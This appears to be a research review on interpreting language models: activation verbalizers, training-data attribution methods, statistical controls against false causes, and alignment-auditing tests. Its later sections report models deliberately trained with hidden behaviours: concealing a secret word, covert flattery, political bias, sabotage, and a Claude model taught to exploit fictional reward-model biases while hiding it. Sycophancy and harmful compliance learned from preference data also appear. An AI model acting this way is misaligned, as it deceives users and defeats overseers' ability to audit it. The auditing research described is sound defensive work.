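Even a true description may contain only what we could have learned by reading the prompt. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two older verbalizers, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions such as which currency a country uses. The verbalizers answered from a model's activations. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model answered the same questions from the original text, without the activations. With Llama, LIT and the text-only copy both averaged 64% over six tasks, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the text-only copy averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

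They also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations. Llama's answers from the rebuilt text were about as good as LIT's answers from the activations, so a verbalizer might do well by recovering the text and reasoning about it. A further test separated knowledge stored in the verbalizer from knowledge stored in the target model, and the descriptions reflected the verbalizer's knowledge.

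This is a serious problem for the guess about yellow. Suppose an NLA describes the activations at "yellow" and mentions school buses. The target model may have activated that concept. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it has probably learned the same associations. It might recover only the word "yellow" from the activations and then make the link to school buses itself.

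Later experiments answer part of the objection. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. They gave it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own activations at four to eight random tokens in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. So the descriptions contained something that Qwen couldn't report from the text. One of the properties was native language, which matters in the case of the Russian reply. The information was in the text, though, since Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone.

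In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer, which recovered the word for most of the models. This is stronger evidence that a verbalizer can reveal something the target model has learned, because the secret comes from the extra training and doesn't appear in an ordinary prompt. Natural language autoencoders have also helped AI agents audit a model with a planted objective.

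But the objection still applies to many uses of NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track an NLA's progress. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* compares real descriptions with ones that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up from maths problems alone. A single made-up description usually gave worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten made-up descriptions matched it. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a description contains anything about how the model solved the problem.

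### Do the descriptions identify causes?

A description that mentions yellow and school buses supports the guess only if it helps us tell whether one led to the other. Karvonen and colleagues tested this using the responses that their agents had investigated. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change a particular behaviour. The edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points in the true cases and by at most 15 points in the false cases.

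Access to an NLA didn't improve the predictions for either of the two models studied. Neither did sparse autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools sometimes helped, for example by revealing a memorised association, but just as often they missed the relevant information or were misleading. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

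Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result with misleading hints. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they had a language model judge from an NLA's description whether the square had caused the error. The accuracy of these judgments stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and a better design for the NLA didn't help. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

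NLAs also give little insight into how models reach wrong answers. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Gemma 3 had to solve 123 fairly easy maths problems without writing out any reasoning. It got 45 right, and in 76% of these cases the descriptions of its activations just before the answer at least hinted at a possible line of reasoning. For the wrong answers, this fell to 14%, and only 6% of the descriptions hinted at a mistake that might explain the answer. Gemma 3 may not have reasoned much about the problems it couldn't solve, or the verbalizer may have guessed the problem and the answer and then invented the steps between them, which is easier when the answer is right.

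NLAs may also lose small differences between prompts. The same researchers changed only the price of a can of soup in a maths problem and compared the activations across versions. For all three NLAs they tested, the average of these activations was a better estimate of each activation than the NLA's reconstruction. The difference between "He likes yellow" and "He likes pink" might be just as small.

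An NLA is therefore better for finding a possible cause than for confirming one. In the school bus driver example, we could compare the NLA's descriptions for "yellow" and "pink" at every token before the reply. If school buses came up repeatedly with "yellow" and never with "pink", we could check for school buses with a separately trained probe, which is less likely to add an association of its own. We could then replace school buses with fire engines in the descriptions, as with the features in an attribution graph, and compare the effect to that of a random change of the same size.

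## Can the association be traced to training data?

The last claim in the guess, about origin, is that training on certain data created the link. This means that if those examples had been missing and the rest of training had stayed the same, the response would have been less likely after this prompt. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate such differences.

The answer depends on how many examples we imagine removing from the training data. Thousands of web pages probably describe school buses as yellow, so removing one would change almost nothing, just as removing one of two cue words from a prompt changes nothing when either is enough to trigger the association. Removing all of the pages might destroy the link. Pages of this kind can therefore have taught a model to connect yellow with school buses even if no particular page did.

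### Retraining without the examples

The direct test is to remove the examples, retrain the model and compare the two models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with small models trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They wanted to know which sentences had taught the models 15 points of English grammar, such as using "this" with "sketch" but not "sketches".

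For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrate it. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 that a formula ranked as most influential, about 2.5% of the data, and trained new models without them. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They started each new model from the same initial weights as an original model and trained it on the remaining sentences in the same order, so neither the starting weights nor the order could explain a difference.

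Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 points of grammar, in all five sets of models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one point lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on other points by a median of only 0.3. This is strong evidence that the chosen sentences, as a group, helped the models learn that point of grammar.

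Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for these comparisons. Training these and the five original models took about 5,700 GPU-hours, although each model had only 67 million weights. At that rate, testing every sentence separately would take around 50 million GPU-hours.

Retraining a model without the suspect examples doesn't otherwise repeat its original training exactly unless we can reproduce its starting weights and the order of its data. If we can't, the new model may lose a strange response by chance. We would then need to train several models with the suspect examples and several without them, and comparing the two groups would give the examples' average effect across training runs.

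### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without retraining the model. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017 (Sindlinger, Güven et al., *Under the Influence*, 2026).

Training looks for weights θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N examples. The loss L(z) of an example z is low when the model gives its tokens a high probability. Suppose that we give z a little extra importance, ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z) instead. The best weights then move by some small amount Δ. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

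∇J(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z) ≈ 0

Before the change, the weights were already at a minimum, so ∇J(θ*) was zero. For a small move, ∇J(θ* + Δ) is therefore about HΔ, where the Hessian H measures how quickly the gradient of J changes. Substituting this gives

HΔ + ε ∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the standard formula for an example's influence on the weights, which *TraceNAS* (2026) states in the same form. To find the effect on the response, we multiply the move by the gradient of the response's log-probability:

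change in log p(y | x) ≈ −ε ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that more training on z would make the response more likely. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so its effect has the opposite sign. Some researchers report the effect of adding an example and others report the effect of removing it, so we have to check which one a score measures before interpreting it.

For example, suppose a model has one weight and 100 training examples, and that H is 2, ∇L(z) is −0.4 and ∇log p(y | x) is 3. The weight moves by −ε × (−0.4)/2 = 0.2ε, so the log-probability changes by 3 × 0.2ε = 0.6ε. Removing z means that ε is −0.01, so the log-probability falls by 0.006 and the response becomes about 0.6% less likely. If H were 20, the effect would be a tenth as large, because moving the weight would increase the loss on the other examples more.

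For a model with 67 million weights, H has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. The simplest method, gradient similarity, leaves H out and checks whether training on z would push the weights in the same direction as training on the response.

### Assumptions that fail in large networks

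The derivation assumes training has reached a minimum and the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train language models to convergence, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. In that case, H may have no usable inverse. Researchers usually fix this by adding a constant to H, but the score then no longer estimates what retraining would do. Dai and colleagues interpret their scores as the trained model's sensitivity to extra weight on a sentence, which is why they needed retraining as a check.

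The formula also scores each training example separately. If a thousand pages contain the same association, each may get a tiny score even though together they account for the model learning it.

Other methods follow the updates made during training, so they don't need to assume that the model reached a minimum. But most assume a simpler training algorithm than AdamW, which is the usual one for language models and uses earlier gradients to adjust the size of each weight's update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected this mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They measured the true effect of an example by leaving it out of one training step and replaying the rest of training. In one experiment with GPT-2, the correction raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For a Llama model with a billion weights, the correlation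 rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The same method can therefore be fairly accurate for one training run and poor for another.

### Searching the training text

We could instead search the training data for the words of the response. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

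The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows. To find the longest match for a passage, it finds where the passage would fall in the index and checks the entries on either side. It repeats this search starting from each token of the reply. It then keeps the matches with the rarest combinations of words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and reply.

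Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the reply. If a search for "school bus driver" finds 40,000 documents, the model has had many chances to learn the phrase. But the same is true of most other jobs, and the search doesn't show whether the phrase appears with the word "yellow".

A more relevant check is to count how often two things occur together in the training data. Suppose that in a million documents, 20,000 contain "yellow" and 1,000 contain "school bus". If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 20 documents to contain both. If 300 do, they occur together 15 times as often as chance predicts, which makes it plausible that a model would learn to link them. The count doesn't show that a particular model learned the link or used it in a particular reply.

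Exact matches can also fall outside the part of a reply that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by an OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in the judgment itself, presumably in part because a judgment is only a few words long, which is also true of "school bus driver". *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) explains that OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches when it displays them, so a highlighted passage may never occur as a whole in the training data.

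A search may also miss the true source because of small changes in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code. Renaming the variables broke longer matches into short ones that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

### Influential text that shares no words with the response

Training on a sentence changes weights that the model also uses for other sentences, so a training example can influence a response without resembling it. For example, one training sentence that influenced a model's choice of "this sketch" over "this sketches" was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." They share no nouns, but both depend on matching a word such as "this" or "those" to the noun after it.

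To test whether shared words could explain their results, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test sentences, after leaving out direct illustrations of the grammar as before. This did less damage than removing the sentences with the highest influence scores. A sentence about lemon-coloured coaches taking pupils to class might likewise strengthen the link between yellow and school buses, but a search for "yellow" or "school buses" would miss it.

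A model can also learn a fact when the obvious texts are removed from its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, then trained a second without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact the first had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, if that half was fairly rare. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The first model knew roughly 660 of these facts. The second did not know 261 of those, but it knew some that the first did not. Some sentences probably escaped the search, and the test was multiple choice, so removing "Warsaw" could make it easier to guess other capitals. Even so, counting how often the two halves of a fact appear together would be a poor guide to which facts the second model knew.

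### Do the scores find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues used these pairs of models to evaluate influence functions. They kept only the test questions that a model answered correctly when its training data included the relevant sentences and incorrectly when it didn't, so those sentences, as a group, were needed for the right answer. They then checked how many of the ten training examples with the highest influence scores came from that group.

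For sentences such as "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"), up to 86% did. For matching "himself" or "herself" to the right person, at most 30% did, while simple word matching reached 100%. For facts, the maximum was 35% with one training set and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

Some of the other high-scoring examples were not mistakes. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention one half can still make an answer more likely in general. But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to a scaling step that favours very short texts.

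The same thing could happen with the school bus driver. The top examples might be texts about school buses that never mention a colour, and these would also make "school bus driver" more likely after "pink". To look for the link's origin, we should compute each example's influence on the log-ratio score, which is its influence on the response after "yellow" minus its influence on the response after "pink". Sindlinger and colleagues made a similar subtraction between right and wrong sentences, which made little difference for facts but was essential for "himself" and "herself".

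Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied why gradient methods miss the right documents. They trained a Qwen model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that a method called TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. Word matching did well throughout, but the invented functions had unique names, which a real association between common words would not have.

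They found that the evidence in a document is usually in a few tokens, while the methods average over all of them. The usual loss makes this worse. Where p is the probability of a token,

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log [p / (1 − p)])

If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the key token a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth. Using the token's log-odds instead removes this factor. In one test, gradient similarity recovered 1% of the right documents. Scoring only the top ten tokens of each document raised this to 30%, using log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Log-odds also improved results on an existing set of real facts, in a test checked by retraining. Poor results with older methods may therefore be due more to the methods than to the associations being untraceable.

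Different kinds of method also tend to choose different examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text similarity as judged by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different families agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Even within a family, rankings agreed only moderately.

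### Running the attribution backwards

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual question. They train one copy of a model briefly on the response and another copy briefly against it, then measure how differently the two copies predict each training example:

score(z) = | loss of z in the first copy − loss of z in the second copy |

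A training example with a high score depends on the same weights as the response, but the score doesn't show whether the example made the response more or less likely. HETA's token scores have the same limitation.

In the main test, they trained a small model for one more step on the top ten examples and measured how much the response's probability changed. For text about Wikipedia subjects, it changed by 78% when their method chose the examples, 57% when word matching did, and 9% when the examples were random. This test takes much less compute than retraining, but it shows the effect of further training on the examples, not their effect during the original training.

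They also retrained models on a small collection of books without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring passages. Removing these passages raised the loss on the response more than removing the passages chosen by three other methods. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four generated texts, too few to estimate how often the method would work.

### When the link came from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, makes an association's origin easier to investigate. We can run the prompt on the versions of the model from before and after each stage. If the response first appears after a particular stage, we can start by searching that stage's training data.

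The result depends on what we measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that much of models' sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with users, was in place before training on preferences began. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which an OLMo model gave up a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after it. To explain one response, we should therefore compare versions of the model on that response rather than on a broad category such as sycophancy.

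Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, and makes the model favour the accepted one over the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a fault in another OLMo model to such pairs. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests if a harmless instruction accompanied them. For each pair, they subtracted the model's average activations on the rejected response from those on the accepted one. They ranked the 378,341 pairs by how closely this difference matched the change in the model's behaviour, then retrained the model on altered data:

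| Change to the training data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |

Many of the top-ranked pairs wrongly favoured complying over refusing. Retraining gives strong evidence that the top-ranked pairs were a large part of the cause of harmful responses. Removing them cut harmful responses by 63% and swapping them by 78%, though swapping random pairs also had some effect. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method. The gradient method worked better for removing 3,000 pairs but worse for removing 30,000. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that methods using an activation direction for a trait were better than ordinary influence functions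 at finding the fine-tuning examples that had made models sycophantic.

Sometimes an association doesn't come from particular training examples. Blank and colleagues tried Xiao and Aranguri's method on their sycophantic model, and removing up to 60,000 pairs barely reduced the sycophancy. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

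The researchers could still trace the cause to how OLMo's developers made the data. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the accepted response and a small model wrote the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. The association came from a slight difference between the two models' responses, spread over more than a hundred thousand ordinary-looking pairs, so reading the pairs one at a time would not have revealed it.

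### When reinforcement learning created it

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, and the effect of each attempt depends on its reward. To trace an association to this training, we therefore need the rewards as well as the text, and developers may not have kept every attempt.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a link between two made-up words in a small Qwen model and tested attribution on it. The model first saw ten examples of the link, and then some of its attempts earned a bonus for using the second word. These rewarded attempts were clearly a cause of the planted response. In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining without them lowered the response's rate by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing equally many random attempts changed nothing.

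Attribution methods still couldn't reliably identify the training data responsible. They seemed to find the right training steps at more than four times the chance rate, but ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the response, did as well or better in two of three runs. That ranking could work because the bonus made scores differ within a group of attempts, and only groups with differing scores produced an update. When Nautiyal tried to find the individual attempts, the results changed between training runs and even between fresh samples from the same model. The gradients of the planted word's tokens pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the evidence is in a few tokens and the rest of the text obscures it.

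A reward can also affect the data used to train later models. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's rewarded outputs as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's data would have found the goblin and gremlin examples, but not the reward that probably led to many of them, because that reward was used to train earlier models.

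### Without the data or the weights

Someone who knows the training data but can't see the weights can train a substitute model on the same data and compute the scores from it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining GPT-2 on 50 random subsets of a dataset and checking how well the scores predicted the results. The rank correlation with the true results was 0.169 for scores from GPT-2 itself, 0.165 for scores from a model two thirds its size, and 0.104 for scores from a model 3% of its size. In a similar test on an image classifier, substitutes with a very different design did much worse, and training them to imitate the original's outputs didn't reliably help.

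The substitute was therefore almost as good as the original, but neither was very accurate. Zhang and colleagues also assumed full access to the training data. Without it, we have no examples to score. Developers can search their own data, which is how a real case like the Russian reply was traced to faulty translation data. Outsiders usually can't. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a summary might show only that a model was trained on many web pages, not which ones.

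Outsiders can still gather indirect evidence. They can count how often "yellow" and "school bus" appear together in a public collection of web text, which probably resembles most developers' data. They can also run the prompt on a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo, and trace that model's response to its data. If models from several companies give the same reply, the association more likely came from ordinary text in all their training data than from the rewards one company used in training.

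They could also train an open model on the suspected kind of text and see whether the response becomes more likely, as Sun and colleagues did with joy and vermilion. If it does, that would show that such text can create the link. To conclude that such text created the link in a closed model, we would also need to know that the model was trained on such text and would not have learned the link otherwise.

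## How often do the methods report a cause that is not there?

Most of the methods described so far return an answer whether or not the guess is right. Attribution always gives some word in the prompt the highest score, and any search through 10,000 features produces a top ten. To know how much to trust an answer, we need to know how often the method gives a similar one when there is nothing to find.

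*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying AI models can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

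### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no learned associations, so it is a good control for these methods. If a method reports a link between yellow and school buses in such a network, the link can't have come from training.

The paper collects failures from every family of methods. Heat maps meant to show which parts of an image affected a network's output can still look sensible after researchers randomise the network's weights. Probes can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a randomised BERT, an early language model.

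Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Researchers often judge their features by how well a written description predicts when each feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for features from trained models and from models with random weights, possibly because random layers largely preserve the structure already in the text. A feature that responds to "yellow" may therefore reflect the prompt rather than anything the model has learned.

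Some causal methods also report causes that are not there. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, look for a mapping between its steps and the model's activations, and check whether swapping activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that a flexible enough mapping gives a near-perfect match even for models that can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Much of the problem therefore comes from allowing mappings that are too flexible.

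We can measure how far a result exceeds what a random network would give. We run the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the model and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the real model's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold.

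When the researchers applied this test to BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they significantly beat probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is in the words themselves. The mistake would be to conclude that the trained model had computed it. (Control tasks for probes address a different worry, that the probe could learn almost any labelling.)

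In a third experiment, the researchers predicted where places are from their names. They kept the learned embeddings of the small model Pythia-160M and randomised only its later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers predicted location clearly better than the random ones, so here the later layers had learned something about geography.

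### Two mechanisms that fit the same observations

A random control doesn't help when two explanations of a trained model fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as the deeper problem.

Its example can be adapted to the school bus driver. Suppose a model has a component A that represents school buses and a component B that directly promotes the word "school". The word "yellow" switches on both, "pink" switches on neither, and the model answers "school bus driver" if at least one is on. One researcher disables B, finds that the answers for both colours stay the same, and concludes that the link runs through the concept of a school bus. Another disables A instead, gets the same result, and concludes that the link is direct.

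| | "Yellow" | "Pink" | "Pink", with A switched on | "Pink", with B switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model answers | Bus driver | Another job | Bus driver | Bus driver |
| Prediction if only A matters | Bus driver | Another job | Bus driver | Another job |
| Prediction if only B matters | Bus driver | Another job | Another job | Bus driver |
| Prediction if both matter | Bus driver | Another job | Bus driver | Bus driver |

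The first two columns fit all three explanations. We can't choose between them by preferring the simplest, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple, and more prompts about yellow and pink wouldn't help either. As with backup components in patching, we also have to test in the other direction, by switching on each component separately in the pink prompt.

We could design that test because we already knew about A and B. In a large network, some backup routes may work only in certain contexts, and we don't know in advance which interventions would reveal them. If we can't distinguish between the explanations, we should report all the ones that still fit the evidence.

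### A procedure for avoiding false causes

The paper's recommendations amount to four steps, which we can apply to a search for features that link yellow with school buses:

1. State the rival explanation before looking at the results. For example, the features might distinguish any two colours and have nothing to do with jobs.
2. Run the whole method on a control where the rival explanation is true. Random weights test whether the words alone could produce the result. Shuffling the labels "yellow" and "pink" among the prompts tests whether chance could. To test the rival in step 1, we could compare two colours that don't change the job.
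3. Correct for the number of things inspected, including any layers, tokens and steering strengths that we tried and abandoned.
4. Repeat the analysis on fresh prompts and with different random seeds, and report how much the result varies.

Several of these controls take little compute, since shuffling labels or randomising one block of a model needs no retraining. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas. We can therefore browse features freely to find a possible cause, as long as we then test it properly.

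Better methods would still need these checks, because showing that a method is better requires a control. According to the paper, many of the improvements so far, such as limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time.

### Screening 10,000 features

Suppose we record 10,000 features on many prompts, half with "yellow" and half with other colours. We list every feature whose activity differs between the two groups by an amount that chance would produce or exceed only 1% of the time. Even if none of the features responds to yellow, we would expect to list about 100. A few might have labels like "vehicles" or "children", and we could easily make up a story that connects them to school buses.

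Now suppose that 50 features do respond to yellow and that the test detects 80% of them. The list contains 40 real features and about 100 false ones, which are 1% of the other 9,950. About 71% of the list is false, even though each test had only a 1% false-positive rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false feature below 5%, we would accept only p-values below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. This threshold is so strict that we would probably miss many real features.

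The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false features on the list. To limit it to 10%, we sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ k × 0.10 / 10,000

and keep the first k features. If k is 30, the threshold is 0.0003. At that threshold we expect 9,950 × 0.0003, or about 3, false features among the 30.

This method can go wrong when features depend on each other in complicated ways, and features are often active together. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts a method called knockoffs to this problem. Knockoffs give each feature an artificial counterpart that has similar correlations but no extra information about the outcome. The counterparts are then used to estimate how many of the listed features are false positives.

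We can correct for testing 10,000 features by shuffling the labels 100 times and recording the highest score of any feature in each shuffle. We then accept only the features whose scores with the real labels beat nearly all of these maximums. We can't instead require each feature to reach a p-value of 0.000005, because the lowest p-value possible with 100 shuffles is 1/101.

We can also retest the 140 features on the original list with fresh prompts. At the same 1% threshold, we would expect about 32 of the 40 real ones to pass and only one of the 100 false ones. But if the yellow prompts were longer than the others in both sets, features that respond to length would pass the retest and every correction above. These methods only address chance differences between samples, so ruling out such features requires better-matched prompts.

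### Tests with planted associations

Researchers measure false alarms by testing a method on controls where there is nothing to find. To measure how often the method finds a real cause, they train an association into a model on purpose and check whether investigators can identify it. The data attribution tests that used invented facts relied on the same idea.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied texts for the target model to continue.

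Sparse autoencoders added little overall, though they could help in particular cases. For one group of models that were sceptical about regulating AI, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16.

Some tools made the agent perform worse by creating false leads, so someone investigating a strange reply may do better without them. Steering the models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool supplied summaries of earlier test conversations, many of them about sabotage. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

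But these success rates don't measure how often the agent reports a false cause, because a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. To measure that, we also need to test models with nothing planted. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the benign ones. This is encouraging, but a procedure that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still pass both of them a quarter of the time.

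If we tested a method on enough models with and without a link, we could work out how far to trust its reports. Suppose it reports a link in 40 of 50 models that have it and in 5 of 50 that don't. A report is then eight times as likely when the link exists. If one in ten guesses that a link exists is right, a report raises the probability of the link from 10% to about 47%.

### Auditing a model trained on 52 fictional biases

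The version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that suggested chocolate for a soup was a test of this kind. Its makers first added fictional documents about an invented University of Oxford paper to its pretraining text. The paper described 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The makers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

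Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked information about the original experiment. They gave the agents different combinations of four tools: conversation with the model, a search of its training data, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. They trained both autoencoders on ordinary text that didn't include the fictional documents.

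Each agent submitted a report on the root cause of the model's behaviour and on as many of the model's odd habits as the agent could find. A report succeeded only if it established that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models, so noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. An agent could show this by naming the Oxford paper, finding the documents, or finding internal activity that represented a habit as such a bias.

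Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Claude's verdicts matched theirs. They also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model. That seems fair, since an earlier grader had undervalued such evidence, but it also helps the NLA's results.

| Training data the agents could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
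|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable benefit |
| First-stage text only | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable benefit |
| All of it | Success rose | No reliable benefit |

Agents with only the first-stage text did better than agents with all the data. Agents tended to assume that the fault came from later training, so those with all the data mostly searched the later training data. Those with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional documents almost immediately. A wrong assumption about where an association came from can therefore cancel the benefit of having more data.

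The sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Sparse autoencoders learn features for concepts that are common in their training text, and ordinary text rarely discusses the biases of reward models. In an earlier audit of the same model, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the fictional documents but failed with one trained without them. The earlier success may therefore have come from indirectly searching the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives the success rate in that audit as 13% for single agents and 42% when researchers pooled many agents' findings. The two audits used different agents, so we can't compare these rates directly with the later ones.

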